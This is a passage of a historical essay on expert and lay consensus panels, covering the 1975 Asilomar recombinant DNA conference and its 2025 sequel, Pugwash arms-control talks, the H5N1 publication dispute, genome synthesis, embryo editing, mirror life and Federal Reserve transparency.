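Opening a panel to outsiders did little by itself to get its advice used. No agency used the statement by the Boston citizens, who had questioned their experts in public. Yet federal rules required institutions with NIH funding to follow the latest edition of the laboratory animal guide, whose authors had deliberated in private. The health department already relied on the guide, while nobody in government had asked for the citizens' advice. Denmark's panels had more influence than most foreign ones, probably because they worked for a board that parliament had created.

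The effect on legitimacy is harder to judge, because people had different reasons for accepting or rejecting a panel. Hendriks drew on interviews with more than 70 people involved in policy and found that some officials and experts doubted that citizens without expertise or a constituency could make a legitimate contribution. Some interest groups resented appearing as witnesses in a debate they were used to leading. A lay panel may therefore reassure the public but lose the confidence of the people who would have to act on its report. Joss's poll measured whether Danes had heard of the conferences, not whether they trusted them.

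Much of the Danish panels' authority may also have come from Denmark's political traditions. *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) connects the conferences to a Danish ideal of the common good in which seeking agreement is part of national identity. Guston thought the Boston organisers could copy the European conferences' format but not their legitimacy, because the organisers had no well-known national institution behind them.

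The Academy dispute is better evidence that partial openness can win over critics. The groups that sued had wanted to attend the committee's deliberations. But when Congress considered the exemption, those groups agreed that the full Act should not apply to the Academy, according to the bill's sponsor in the Congressional Record's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997). The bill let committees keep drafting in private but gave critics the members' names, a chance to object to them and access to most evidence sessions.

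## Did the 1975 Asilomar conference settle the risks of recombinant DNA?

In February 1975 the National Academy of Sciences sponsored a closed meeting at Asilomar, a seaside conference centre in California, where about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met to decide whether research on recombinant DNA could go ahead safely. Scientists make recombinant DNA by using enzymes to cut up DNA from different organisms and then joining the pieces. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies the foreign genes as it multiplies, and one cell can become 100 billion in a day.

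The participants agreed on safety rules, and 16 months later NIH made a version of them a condition of its research grants. Few medical consensus statements have had an effect so quickly. People still disagree about whether the rules were needed and whether scientists should have been the ones to write them.

### From a phone call to a moratorium

In 1971 researchers in biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a young virologist, telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed him at first, according to *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a Science History Institute podcast that draws on tapes of the conference. After talking to colleagues, lawyers and philosophers, Berg could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk and stopped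 it that December.

The technique soon became much easier. In 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about a method he had developed with Stanley Cohen of Stanford for joining DNA from any two organisms. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that the audience voted to ask the Academy to examine the risks, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg.

In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind produced self-copying DNA that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other joined self-copying DNA to genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that the letter also asked researchers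 to think hard before putting any animal DNA into plasmids, the small self-copying loops of DNA found in bacteria.

Grace found that everyone observed the pause, although some scientists disagreed with it. The field was small, and most of its members knew one another and depended on one another for materials. Cohen recalled that only one known plasmid was suitable at first, and that colleagues had to write to him to get it.

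### Who came, and on what terms

In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain that they limited attendance to allow "the most frank and searching analysis" of the risks. They invited people who were doing or planning the research, people chosen by the session chairs, and experts on hazards, but did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific agencies. Of the 155 participants, 83 worked in the United States, 51 worked abroad, and 21 were journalists.

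The journalists had asked to come, and the organisers let them in on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Their tape recorders still caused alarm at the first session. Cohen later admitted that he was the scientist whom *Rolling Stone* had described hiding his face behind a hat. The organisers made their own recordings, promised to use them only for the archive, and proposed that the Academy forbid anyone to copy them.

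Few people at the conference wanted the research to stop. Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and a leading member of the left-wing group Science for the People, was invited only after Pollack had declined. Beckwith also declined, because he did not want to be the only participant in favour of a complete halt. His group sent an open letter comparing the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes.

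### How the participants agreed

For most of the first three days, the scientists talked about science. Alexander Capron, one of four lawyers present, noticed them queuing for the only payphone after each session to tell colleagues at home about new results. The scientists most favored a technical solution, breeding bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Cohen said that relying on these bacteria, which did not yet exist, sounded like waiting for the Messiah.

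Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, and her husband Daniel, a lawyer, privately asked Capron to unsettle the scientists. On the third evening Capron told them they were making ethical judgements, and that a group like theirs was not competent to weigh the risks to society against the benefits. Another lawyer, Roger Dworkin, warned of multi-million-dollar lawsuits, which juries with no scientific training would help to decide.

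The organisers wrote a draft statement that night, and the group had to leave the site by noon the next day. Participants debated the draft section by section, amended it and voted by show of hands. Nearly all supported it. Grace names Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg as voting against. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now objected to rules based on risks that nobody could measure. Another participant, Ephraim Anderson, complained that the organisers were not giving people time to consider the documents.

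The vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. People who wanted a ban were among the most likely opponents, but most of them had not been invited or had stayed away. The participants also did not vote on the final text. The organisers rewrote it after the meeting, taking account of letters sent in later, and removed a section on monitoring compliance that nobody had discussed. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences approved the result on 20 May, according to the Academy's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

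### What they agreed to do

The central idea was to match the strength of the safeguards to the estimated risk. Safeguards could be physical, such as sealed rooms, or biological, using bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive or spread outside the laboratory. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set four levels of safeguards and listed experiments to put off.

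| Risk level | Examples of experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from warm-blooded animals or animal viruses | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
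| High | The more dangerous work with disease-causing organisms | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Not to be done yet | DNA from highly dangerous germs; toxin genes; cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products | None thought adequate |

The Asilomar agreement forbade some feasible experiments and made others slower and more expensive, so it went beyond the points nobody disputed. It also ended the moratorium for most research, so the people who voted for it gained something too.

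### What they left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of medical applications, commercial uses and biological weapons. Berg later said this was deliberate, partly because time was short and partly because such applications were speculative and far off. Human genetic engineering was certainly not imminent, but people were already worried about it. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a medical journal that called it "widely discussed by layman and scientists alike" in May 1973. According to Inf'OGM, the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the conference had not explicitly considered where the research might lead, including to the genetic engineering of humans.

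Biological weapons seemed to be a matter for diplomats. The Biological Weapons Convention, an international treaty, came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). But the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and some of its delegates at Asilomar were involved, according to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons, was absent. Cobb argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025) that Meselson would have helped the others understand the threat. Discussing weapons at Asilomar probably could not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it might have made the scientists less confident that the treaty had dealt with the problem.

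The silence about money is harder to defend. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was furious to learn that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Almost nobody else at the meeting knew. Cobb thinks that if a reporter had found out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

### How a recommendation became a rule

NIH published draft guidelines in December 1975 and the final version in June 1976. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes them as based largely on the Asilomar discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. The committee that drafted them consisted mainly of biomedical researchers.

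The guidelines had force because a university laboratory that ignored them could lose its federal grants, whereas a doctor who ignored an NIH consensus statement lost nothing. But companies without federal grants did not have to follow the guidelines. Despite widespread calls for more civilian control, Congress never extended the rules to private work, an outcome the historian Susan Wright called a "non-decision".

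Some rules would probably have come without the conference. A British working party had reported to Parliament on the same kind of experiment in January 1975, and NIH already had an advisory committee on recombinant DNA by the time the Asilomar statement was complete. The conference's most plausible contribution was a detailed scheme that NIH could adopt quickly, with the support of most of the people who would have to follow it.

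### The city that wrote its own rules

In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and a local newspaper ran a cover story on the dispute on 8 June. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years, held public hearings. He asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city council then imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor.

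The board reached conclusions close to those of the Asilomar organising committee, though nobody on that committee would have chosen such a panel. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health checks for laboratory workers. The council made these recommendations law, banned P4 work and set up a city committee to oversee the universities. The board had lay members, like the Danish citizens' panels. Unlike the Boston panel on telecommunications, it had been appointed by a public body that was waiting for its advice.

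The law still affected research. David Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

Companies came to value the local rules. When the biotechnology firm Biogen looked for a site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge to the neighbouring towns because the city had already been through its dispute over the research. A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules, and met 200 suspicious residents and officials who seemed ready to ban the work. It eventually moved to Cambridge too. By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed rules on recombinant DNA.

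### Did the consensus fail when the rules were loosened?

Grace reports that the national rules loosened as new information emerged and placed few constraints on research by 2015. Scheffler links the loosening to the Reagan administration's support for deregulation and business. Both explanations could be true, since a government that wants fewer rules will readily accept evidence that they are unnecessary.

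The Asilomar participants expected the rules to change. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start, called their risk levels "interim assignments" to be raised or lowered with experience, and recommended annual meetings to reassess the dangers. They also wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected. Loosening the rules was therefore consistent with the agreement. The principle of matching safeguards to risk has lasted, and laboratories around the world still use four biosafety levels that the conference helped to shape.

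This flexibility makes the conference harder to judge. If stricter and looser rules would both have counted as the agreement working, the change in rules cannot show that the agreement was sound. It is more useful to ask whether the original fears were reasonable.

No recombinant organism has caused a disaster in fifty years. That could mean the precautions worked or were never needed. The second explanation is more likely for most experiments, because no disaster followed when regulators relaxed the rules and industry began growing the bacteria in far larger volumes. DNA also often moves between species in nature, which Grace notes was not known in 1975. Cohen later said that the warnings had come "out of thin air", and Boyer thought everyone had overreacted somewhat. Watson wrote an editorial called "Trying to Bury Asilomar".

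Their hindsight does not prove that caution was a mistake. In 1975 nobody could measure the danger, and the pause lasted about seven months. Some precautions were useful anyway. Scientists from other fields were starting this work without established safety habits, and Berg considered better physical safety in laboratories one of the conference's most important results.

### Self-regulation and distrust

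Berg, Singer and Baltimore regarded the conference as a success because research resumed under rules that most scientists accepted. Critics say this aim was too narrow. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes Baltimore telling an audience in 1974 that the coming meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he thought would restrict researchers too much. It also quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the meeting had concentrated on the safety of the tools, "on the means, not the ends".

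Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, a *Science* article for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, accepts that self-regulation protected scientists' freedom for a time but argues that it eventually led to "reactive distrust". The history of Greater Boston partly supports him. In Somerville, an alderman asked scientists how residents were supposed to feel about work that had frightened experts five years earlier. Scientists had issued their warnings in public but withdrew them after discussion largely among themselves, so everyone else had to trust that the change was justified.

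But the distrust had local causes too. Harvard had announced its laboratory in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, and residents near Boston's hospitals were already angry about a planned power station. Distrust could also fade. When Biogen applied to expand in Cambridge in 1982, no citizen came to the hearings to object, even though a technician at the firm had poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink that June. By then the city had its own rules and inspections, and it wanted jobs and tax revenue. On this evidence, giving outsiders some control reassured them more than the experts' agreement had.

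Later scientists have often treated Asilomar as a model, but its circumstances were unusual. Grace studied it to see what it could teach people preparing for risks from AI. She found that recombinant DNA was not an easy case, because the danger was uncertain and experts had to rely heavily on intuition. But the people who raised the alarm were leaders of the field, and three of the five organisers were or became Nobel laureates. Grace also lists the cooperation of funding bodies, the threat of legal liability and the size of the field among the factors that seemed to matter. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the field was small enough in 1975 for researchers to keep the work more or less under control. He no longer thinks that researchers alone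 should decide.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

About 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for a conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers tried to correct the narrowness of the first meeting. They invited social scientists, policymakers, artists, activists and members of Indigenous groups, and about a fifth of the participants were early-career researchers. Biological weapons were now on the agenda, along with AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

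The group was too varied to agree on a single statement, so participants spent about three months drafting and endorsing separate documents, which they called "entreaties". Each entreaty needed support from only 10 per cent of those attending, or about 30 people, and 27 entreaties reached this threshold. One condemned biological weapons. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes another, on AI in biology, which proposed levels of access to data modelled on the biosafety levels. Two dealt with using genetic engineering in conservation, and Cobb, who attended, reports that both only set out the arguments on each side.

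According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the scientists in 1975 promised to restrain themselves, and NIH could turn their promise into a rule. The 2025 group issued entreaties asking other people to act, so regulators had no promise to enforce. The article praises a 2026 analysis of the entreaties, by Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt, for accepting disagreement rather than forcing a consensus. But an entreaty needed only 10 per cent support, so readers cannot tell whether the other 90 per cent disagreed with it or had never read it.

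The broader guest list did not satisfy critics either. Forty-nine organisations and 41 individuals signed an open statement rejecting the conference as "a closed-door event of screened participants", according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). Several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but did not get in. The organisers asked journalists to register and encouraged them to publish nothing until the conference ended, and any working discussion could go off the record.

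Naomi Kosmehl, who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, was admitted to the meeting. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* (2025), she writes that most participants worked in biotechnology and worried more about the public's lack of trust than about safety. Kosmehl opposes the industry, but Cobb's friendlier account also records large gaps in the discussion. Participants did not debate human genetic engineering, and they said little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had proposed that topic.

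Even a firm promise might have achieved less than one did in 1975, when access to the technology was easier to control. In 1974, a scientist who wanted to copy Cohen's experiment had to ask him for the plasmid. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses known to cause disease in humans out of its training data. According to Rice University, a user put the missing data back and posted the new version online within a month of the model's publication.

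## What did other closed meetings on dangerous technologies achieve?

The Asilomar scientists had a research agency ready to turn their advice into rules. Experts on nuclear arms, dangerous viruses, human genomes and artificial life have also held closed meetings, but their backing was less certain. For each meeting, it matters whom the organisers left out, what the participants agreed, who acted on the agreement and whether it lasted.

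### Pugwash and the nuclear test ban

The Pugwash Conferences on nuclear arms began in 1957, when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss the subject together. They are the best-known example of Track II dialogue, or unofficial talks between influential people from rival states. Participants came as individuals, mostly avoided publicity, and passed what they heard on to officials they knew at home.

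Governments still influenced who came and what they could do. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) discusses research showing that China controlled its delegation for its own purposes. In the early 1960s the US State Department barred some government advisers from pursuing talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Japanese participants wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point.

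By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked over how to detect secret underground nuclear tests, which cause tremors that can resemble earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a network of sealed automatic recorders, or "black boxes". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1962), the scientists expected the recorders to supply so much data that very few inspections would be needed.

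The idea reached both leaders within three months. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy in December as though the United States had already accepted it. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves and that none of them was a seismologist. He thought their agreement showed only that the idea deserved study. The scientists' unofficial status had helped them agree, but it also let governments easily disown the agreement.

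The governments never agreed on the number of inspections. Kennedy's negotiators had lowered their demand from between 12 and 20 a year to between eight and ten, while Khrushchev offered two or three. *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) reports that the Americans eventually settled for seven, but that was still too many for the Soviet side. The 1963 treaty therefore allowed underground tests to continue.

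The black boxes were meant to solve the problem of underground tests, but the test ban treaty left those tests out, which weakens the claim that Pugwash produced it. American negotiators had also suggested unmanned stations before the London conference, as a supplement to staffed ones. The scientists may have helped to keep the talks going, which would be a real but smaller achievement.

### Who persuaded the Soviet Union to limit missile defences?

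Historians have a stronger case that Pugwash influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited each side to two sites for missiles that shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and a 1974 change reduced this to one.

American scientists had come to think that missile defences were dangerous. If one country could stop most incoming missiles, its rival would build more to get through. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then only have to stop the missiles the other side had left. This argument was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose military still planned to strike first if it expected an attack.

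Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell political scientist who worked in the Soviet archives, argues that the Americans at Pugwash and related meetings persuaded Soviet scientists, who then influenced their leaders. Rani, a researcher, tested each step of this argument in a case study published on the Effective Altruism Forum.

She found strong evidence that Soviet participants changed their minds. The head of their delegation was apparently deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. She found only weak evidence that the scientists then changed government policy. They had personal and institutional connections to Soviet leaders, but there is little record of what they told those leaders, who would also have heard the same argument from American officials during the treaty negotiations.

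Whether Soviet leaders would have given up missile defence without the scientists' warning depends on what they thought of their own technology. If their advisers had already told them that it would not work, they would have lost little by giving it up to please the Americans. If they were still hopeful, the warning may have been decisive. Evangelista favours the second account, and Rani considers the two about equally likely.

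Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, gave Pugwash much more credit. In a 1972 report, partly reproduced in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he listed six agreements that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the missile treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But he was writing to justify continued government support for the group, so he had a reason to overstate its influence. Evangelista lists other causes of Soviet–American cooperation, such as the cost of the arms race and the rough equality of the two arsenals.

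The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002, but Rani doubts that it prevented much. Neither country had near-term plans for a defence that could stop a full-scale attack, so for much of its life the treaty may not have required either side to give up anything it badly wanted. The Soviet stock of warheads also kept growing quickly after 1972. Rani thinks the treaty did more good by improving relations and making later agreements easier to negotiate.

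### Two verdicts on the bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird-flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Natural H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, whether the results were safe to publish.

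The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) contains the official documents. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back. In January the researchers and others in their field announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which US funding agencies also agreed to observe.

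The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a closed meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, editors from both journals, and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. The group rejected the board's solution because nobody had a system for passing the missing details to the health officials who needed them, and knowledgeable scientists could work out what the journals had removed. The participants preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public. They wanted the pause to continue until then.

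WHO's published "consensus points" mention no dissent. But WHO official Keiji Fukuda told a press briefing that two participants had not supported full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). They were Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the US infectious-disease institute.

The two groups had different members and different tasks. The board weighed the danger of misuse against the benefits of publication, whereas WHO asked its guests for practical solutions and told them not to debate the wider issues. Peter Sandman, a consultant on risk communication, told CIDRAP News that the Geneva group was probably weighted against restrictions because many participants were scientists and WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share flu viruses. He thought society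 should decide how much safety is enough, not "experts who have a horse in the race". But people who worked with flu viruses were also well placed to know that removing the details would not keep them secret.

On 29 and 30 March the American board met in closed session to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications, replacing the unanimous advice it had given just over three months earlier.

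The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse and that its public health benefits were distant. Unlike WHO, the board published both sides' reasons.

Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, accused officials of arranging the session to get this result. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* quotes his complaint that the agenda and speakers gave a "one-sided" picture. (Osterholm heads the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News.) Amy Patterson, the official responsible, denied the charge and said that the board's task had been to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its view of the originals (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda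 for NSABB*).

Patterson had a point, because the board had seen clarifications and unpublished data that it lacked in December, and new evidence is a good reason to change a recommendation. But the new evidence does not show that the selection of speakers was balanced, and outsiders could not check because the session was closed and included a classified briefing.

The US government accepted the new advice in April, and both papers eventually appeared. A policy it had issued in late March did more than either meeting to govern later experiments. The policy required federal agencies to review the research they conducted or funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and to consider refusing or ending funding if they could not reduce the risks enough. The board had been asked for advice after the papers were written, but agencies could now act before an experiment began.

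### The Harvard meeting on building a human genome

On 10 May 2016, about 150 invited scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs met at Harvard to discuss making a complete human genome from chemicals. They planned to put the genome into laboratory cells, which is far from making a person. According to Boston Magazine's *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis*, the invitation forbade recipients to invite journalists or tweet about the meeting. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, posted that part of the invitation online the day before the meeting. He had been invited but chose not to attend, according to a report carried by the website Madan.

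Endy and the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, then at Northwestern University, published their objections in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?* (2016) on the day of the meeting. They argued that most of the first participants had a material interest in going ahead, and that the discussion should have included philosophers, theologians and critics from the start. As a practical warning, they noted that after scientists made a polio virus from scratch in 2002, a public funder cancelled support for DNA synthesis research, including work that had nothing to do with viruses.

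Endy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of the technology. He had co-founded a company that made DNA, and he and Zoloth wanted better tools for making it. They thought synthesizing less controversial genomes would be a better way to develop those tools.

George Church, one of the meeting's leaders, wanted to move from reading genetic material to writing it. The organisers went ahead, and the group later set out its plan in *Science*, according to *Humans 2.0*, a WIRED UK article. The participants had met to launch a project, not to agree on limits, so the meeting cannot show whether a private agreement on risk would last. It does show how secrecy can damage legitimacy. The plan soon became public, but meeting in private had already given critics a reason to distrust the people behind it.

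### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that future generations inherit the change. In January 2015 a small private meeting in Napa, California, whose participants included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, led to a public appeal to scientists not to try it in patients yet. That December, American, British and Chinese academies held a much larger summit in Washington. The organisers said clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that a proposed use was appropriate.

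The summit was far more open than the Harvard meeting, with wide press coverage and speakers from a range of disciplines. Even so, *Behind Closed Doors*, by the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, records that the group and others had criticised the summit as not inclusive enough.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Neither of the summit's conditions had been met. The summit's statement had not named anyone to decide when they were met, or given anyone the power to stop a scientist who disagreed. A Chinese court jailed He for three years under national law, but only in December 2019, after the births.

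The births show that the statement did not restrain everyone, though other scientists may have given up similar plans because of it. Such decisions leave few traces. But even one defection mattered, because the children's descendants could inherit the changes.

### The warnings about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade immune systems and cause disease in people, animals and plants (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026).

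Some of the authors had decided to give up their own work towards mirror life. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they did not believe that anyone was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards them. The accounts may differ because researchers make mirror-image molecules for other purposes, and those molecules could later become parts of a cell.

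Support for the warning grew through a series of meetings. At the 2025 Asilomar anniversary, nearly 100 people signed an appeal not to create mirror life unless later research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to ECOticias, a news site. Meetings in Paris and Manchester followed, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells.

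The participants found it harder to agree on earlier stages of the research. Mirror-image proteins can last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which could make them useful as drugs. But NTI, an American security organisation, argues in *Risky Business* that a complete mirror organism would have no practical benefit. However, the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a session with 125 biosafety officers, scientists, policy analysts and others, and reports that some people see mirror life as an attractive basis for manufacturing or medicine.

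By 2026 the agreement had lasted but had not faced a serious test. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical in July. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, concluded in March that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts. The restraint was also largely voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders as a first step, in the hope that governments would later take stronger action.

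### Access, enforcement and defection

Three conditions help to explain why these meetings had different results: whether the participants could reach people with power, whether someone could enforce what they agreed, and whether only a few actors could break the agreement.

| Case | Access to decision-makers | Who could enforce limits | Who could break them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and missile defences | Soviet scientists knew senior leaders | The two governments | The two governments | Treaty in force from 1972 to 2002 |
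| Bird-flu papers | The board advised the US government | Journals and funders | Laboratories able to repeat the work | First advice reversed; new funding policy |
| Harvard genome meeting | Little needed | Nobody | No limits agreed | Project went ahead |
| Heritable genome editing | National academies took part | National regulators and courts | Any team with the skills and willing patients | Broken within three years |
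| Mirror life | Growing, through international bodies | Funders and governments, if they choose to | Few teams now, probably more later | Not yet tested |

Scientists' access to leaders seems to have helped most when the leaders already had reasons to agree. Soviet leaders wanted an arms-control success, and the scientists gave them another argument for one. Access may also help less when scientists from the two countries meet often. Evangelista points out that Chinese and American scientists meet far more often than Soviet and American scientists did, so talks between Chinese and American arms-control experts are less special.

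Despite the experts' access, the bird-flu advice did not last, because officials could consult a second group of experts and get the opposite advice. The funding policy had a better chance of lasting because it did not require experts to keep agreeing, but it covered only research that the US government conducted or paid for.

The number of parties who could break an agreement may matter even more. Only two governments had to keep the missile treaty, and each could watch the other, whereas the genome-editing statement needed restraint from every scientist in the world who could do the work. Five well-known cases cannot prove that these conditions decide the outcome, and Rani chose Pugwash partly because it looked like a big success. Less famous dialogues may have had the same advantages and achieved nothing.

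The number of actors in mirror life is now closer to that of the missile treaty, but this cannot be relied on to last. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that secrecy would be impossible and destabilising, because many countries have the necessary materials and skills, and that lasting prevention needs China's cooperation. Slides from a National Academies meeting on mirror life suggest considering a more practical control, monitoring who buys short strands of mirror-image genetic material. Suppliers could then notice a dangerous project before anyone had built a mirror genome, even if the buyer had never signed a statement.

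## Does closing the door improve an expert discussion?

People who organise closed meetings expect experts to reason better without an audience. Few researchers have tested this, because such meetings seldom leave a full record. The committee that sets interest rates at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, is an exception. For years its members believed that nobody outside would read what they said. In 1993 they learned that staff had kept transcripts and that the public would soon see them, so researchers can compare what the same people said before and after.

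### Arguments for and against privacy

An expert who speaks in public has a reputation to protect. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) models a committee whose members care about how competent they look. If they know that outsiders will learn what they said, they may hold back an objection for fear of seeming uninformed. In private, experts can try out a half-formed idea, admit doubt or contradict their employer. Meade and Stasavage note that James Madison considered secrecy critical to the success of the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution.

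Privacy also makes it easier to back down. A review published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes the argument that outsiders who see only the outcome cannot tell who changed position. Participants then don't have to defend an opening position just to look consistent.

The political theorist Jon Elster argued that participants can trade concessions or make threats in private, whereas in front of an audience even selfish participants have to offer reasons that others could accept. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* quotes his description of an ideal in which rational discussion "would tend to produce unanimous preferences". Bargaining can produce unanimity too, and readers of a joint statement cannot tell whether discussion or bargaining led to it.

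Weak claims may also go unchallenged in a closed meeting because the people who would object are not there. Simone Chambers, a political scientist who has written on secrecy, told the news site IVN that people who deliberate in private must be ready to justify doing so. *Secret Government* (2021) recommends that legislators deliberate behind closed doors, but only if outsiders can hold them to account and the participants are chosen in a particular way.

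Both sides could be right, since privacy might make people franker and also let them get away with poorer reasons. Only evidence from real discussions can show which effect is larger.

### How the Federal Reserve came to publish its discussions

The committee's 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one meeting. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) explains that staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members knew about the taping but thought the tapes were later erased. Staff did record over the tapes, but they typed out the discussion first and kept a copy.

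Most members found out about the transcripts in October 1993, when a congressman was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, each after five years. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that members needed to test half-formed ideas, and that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

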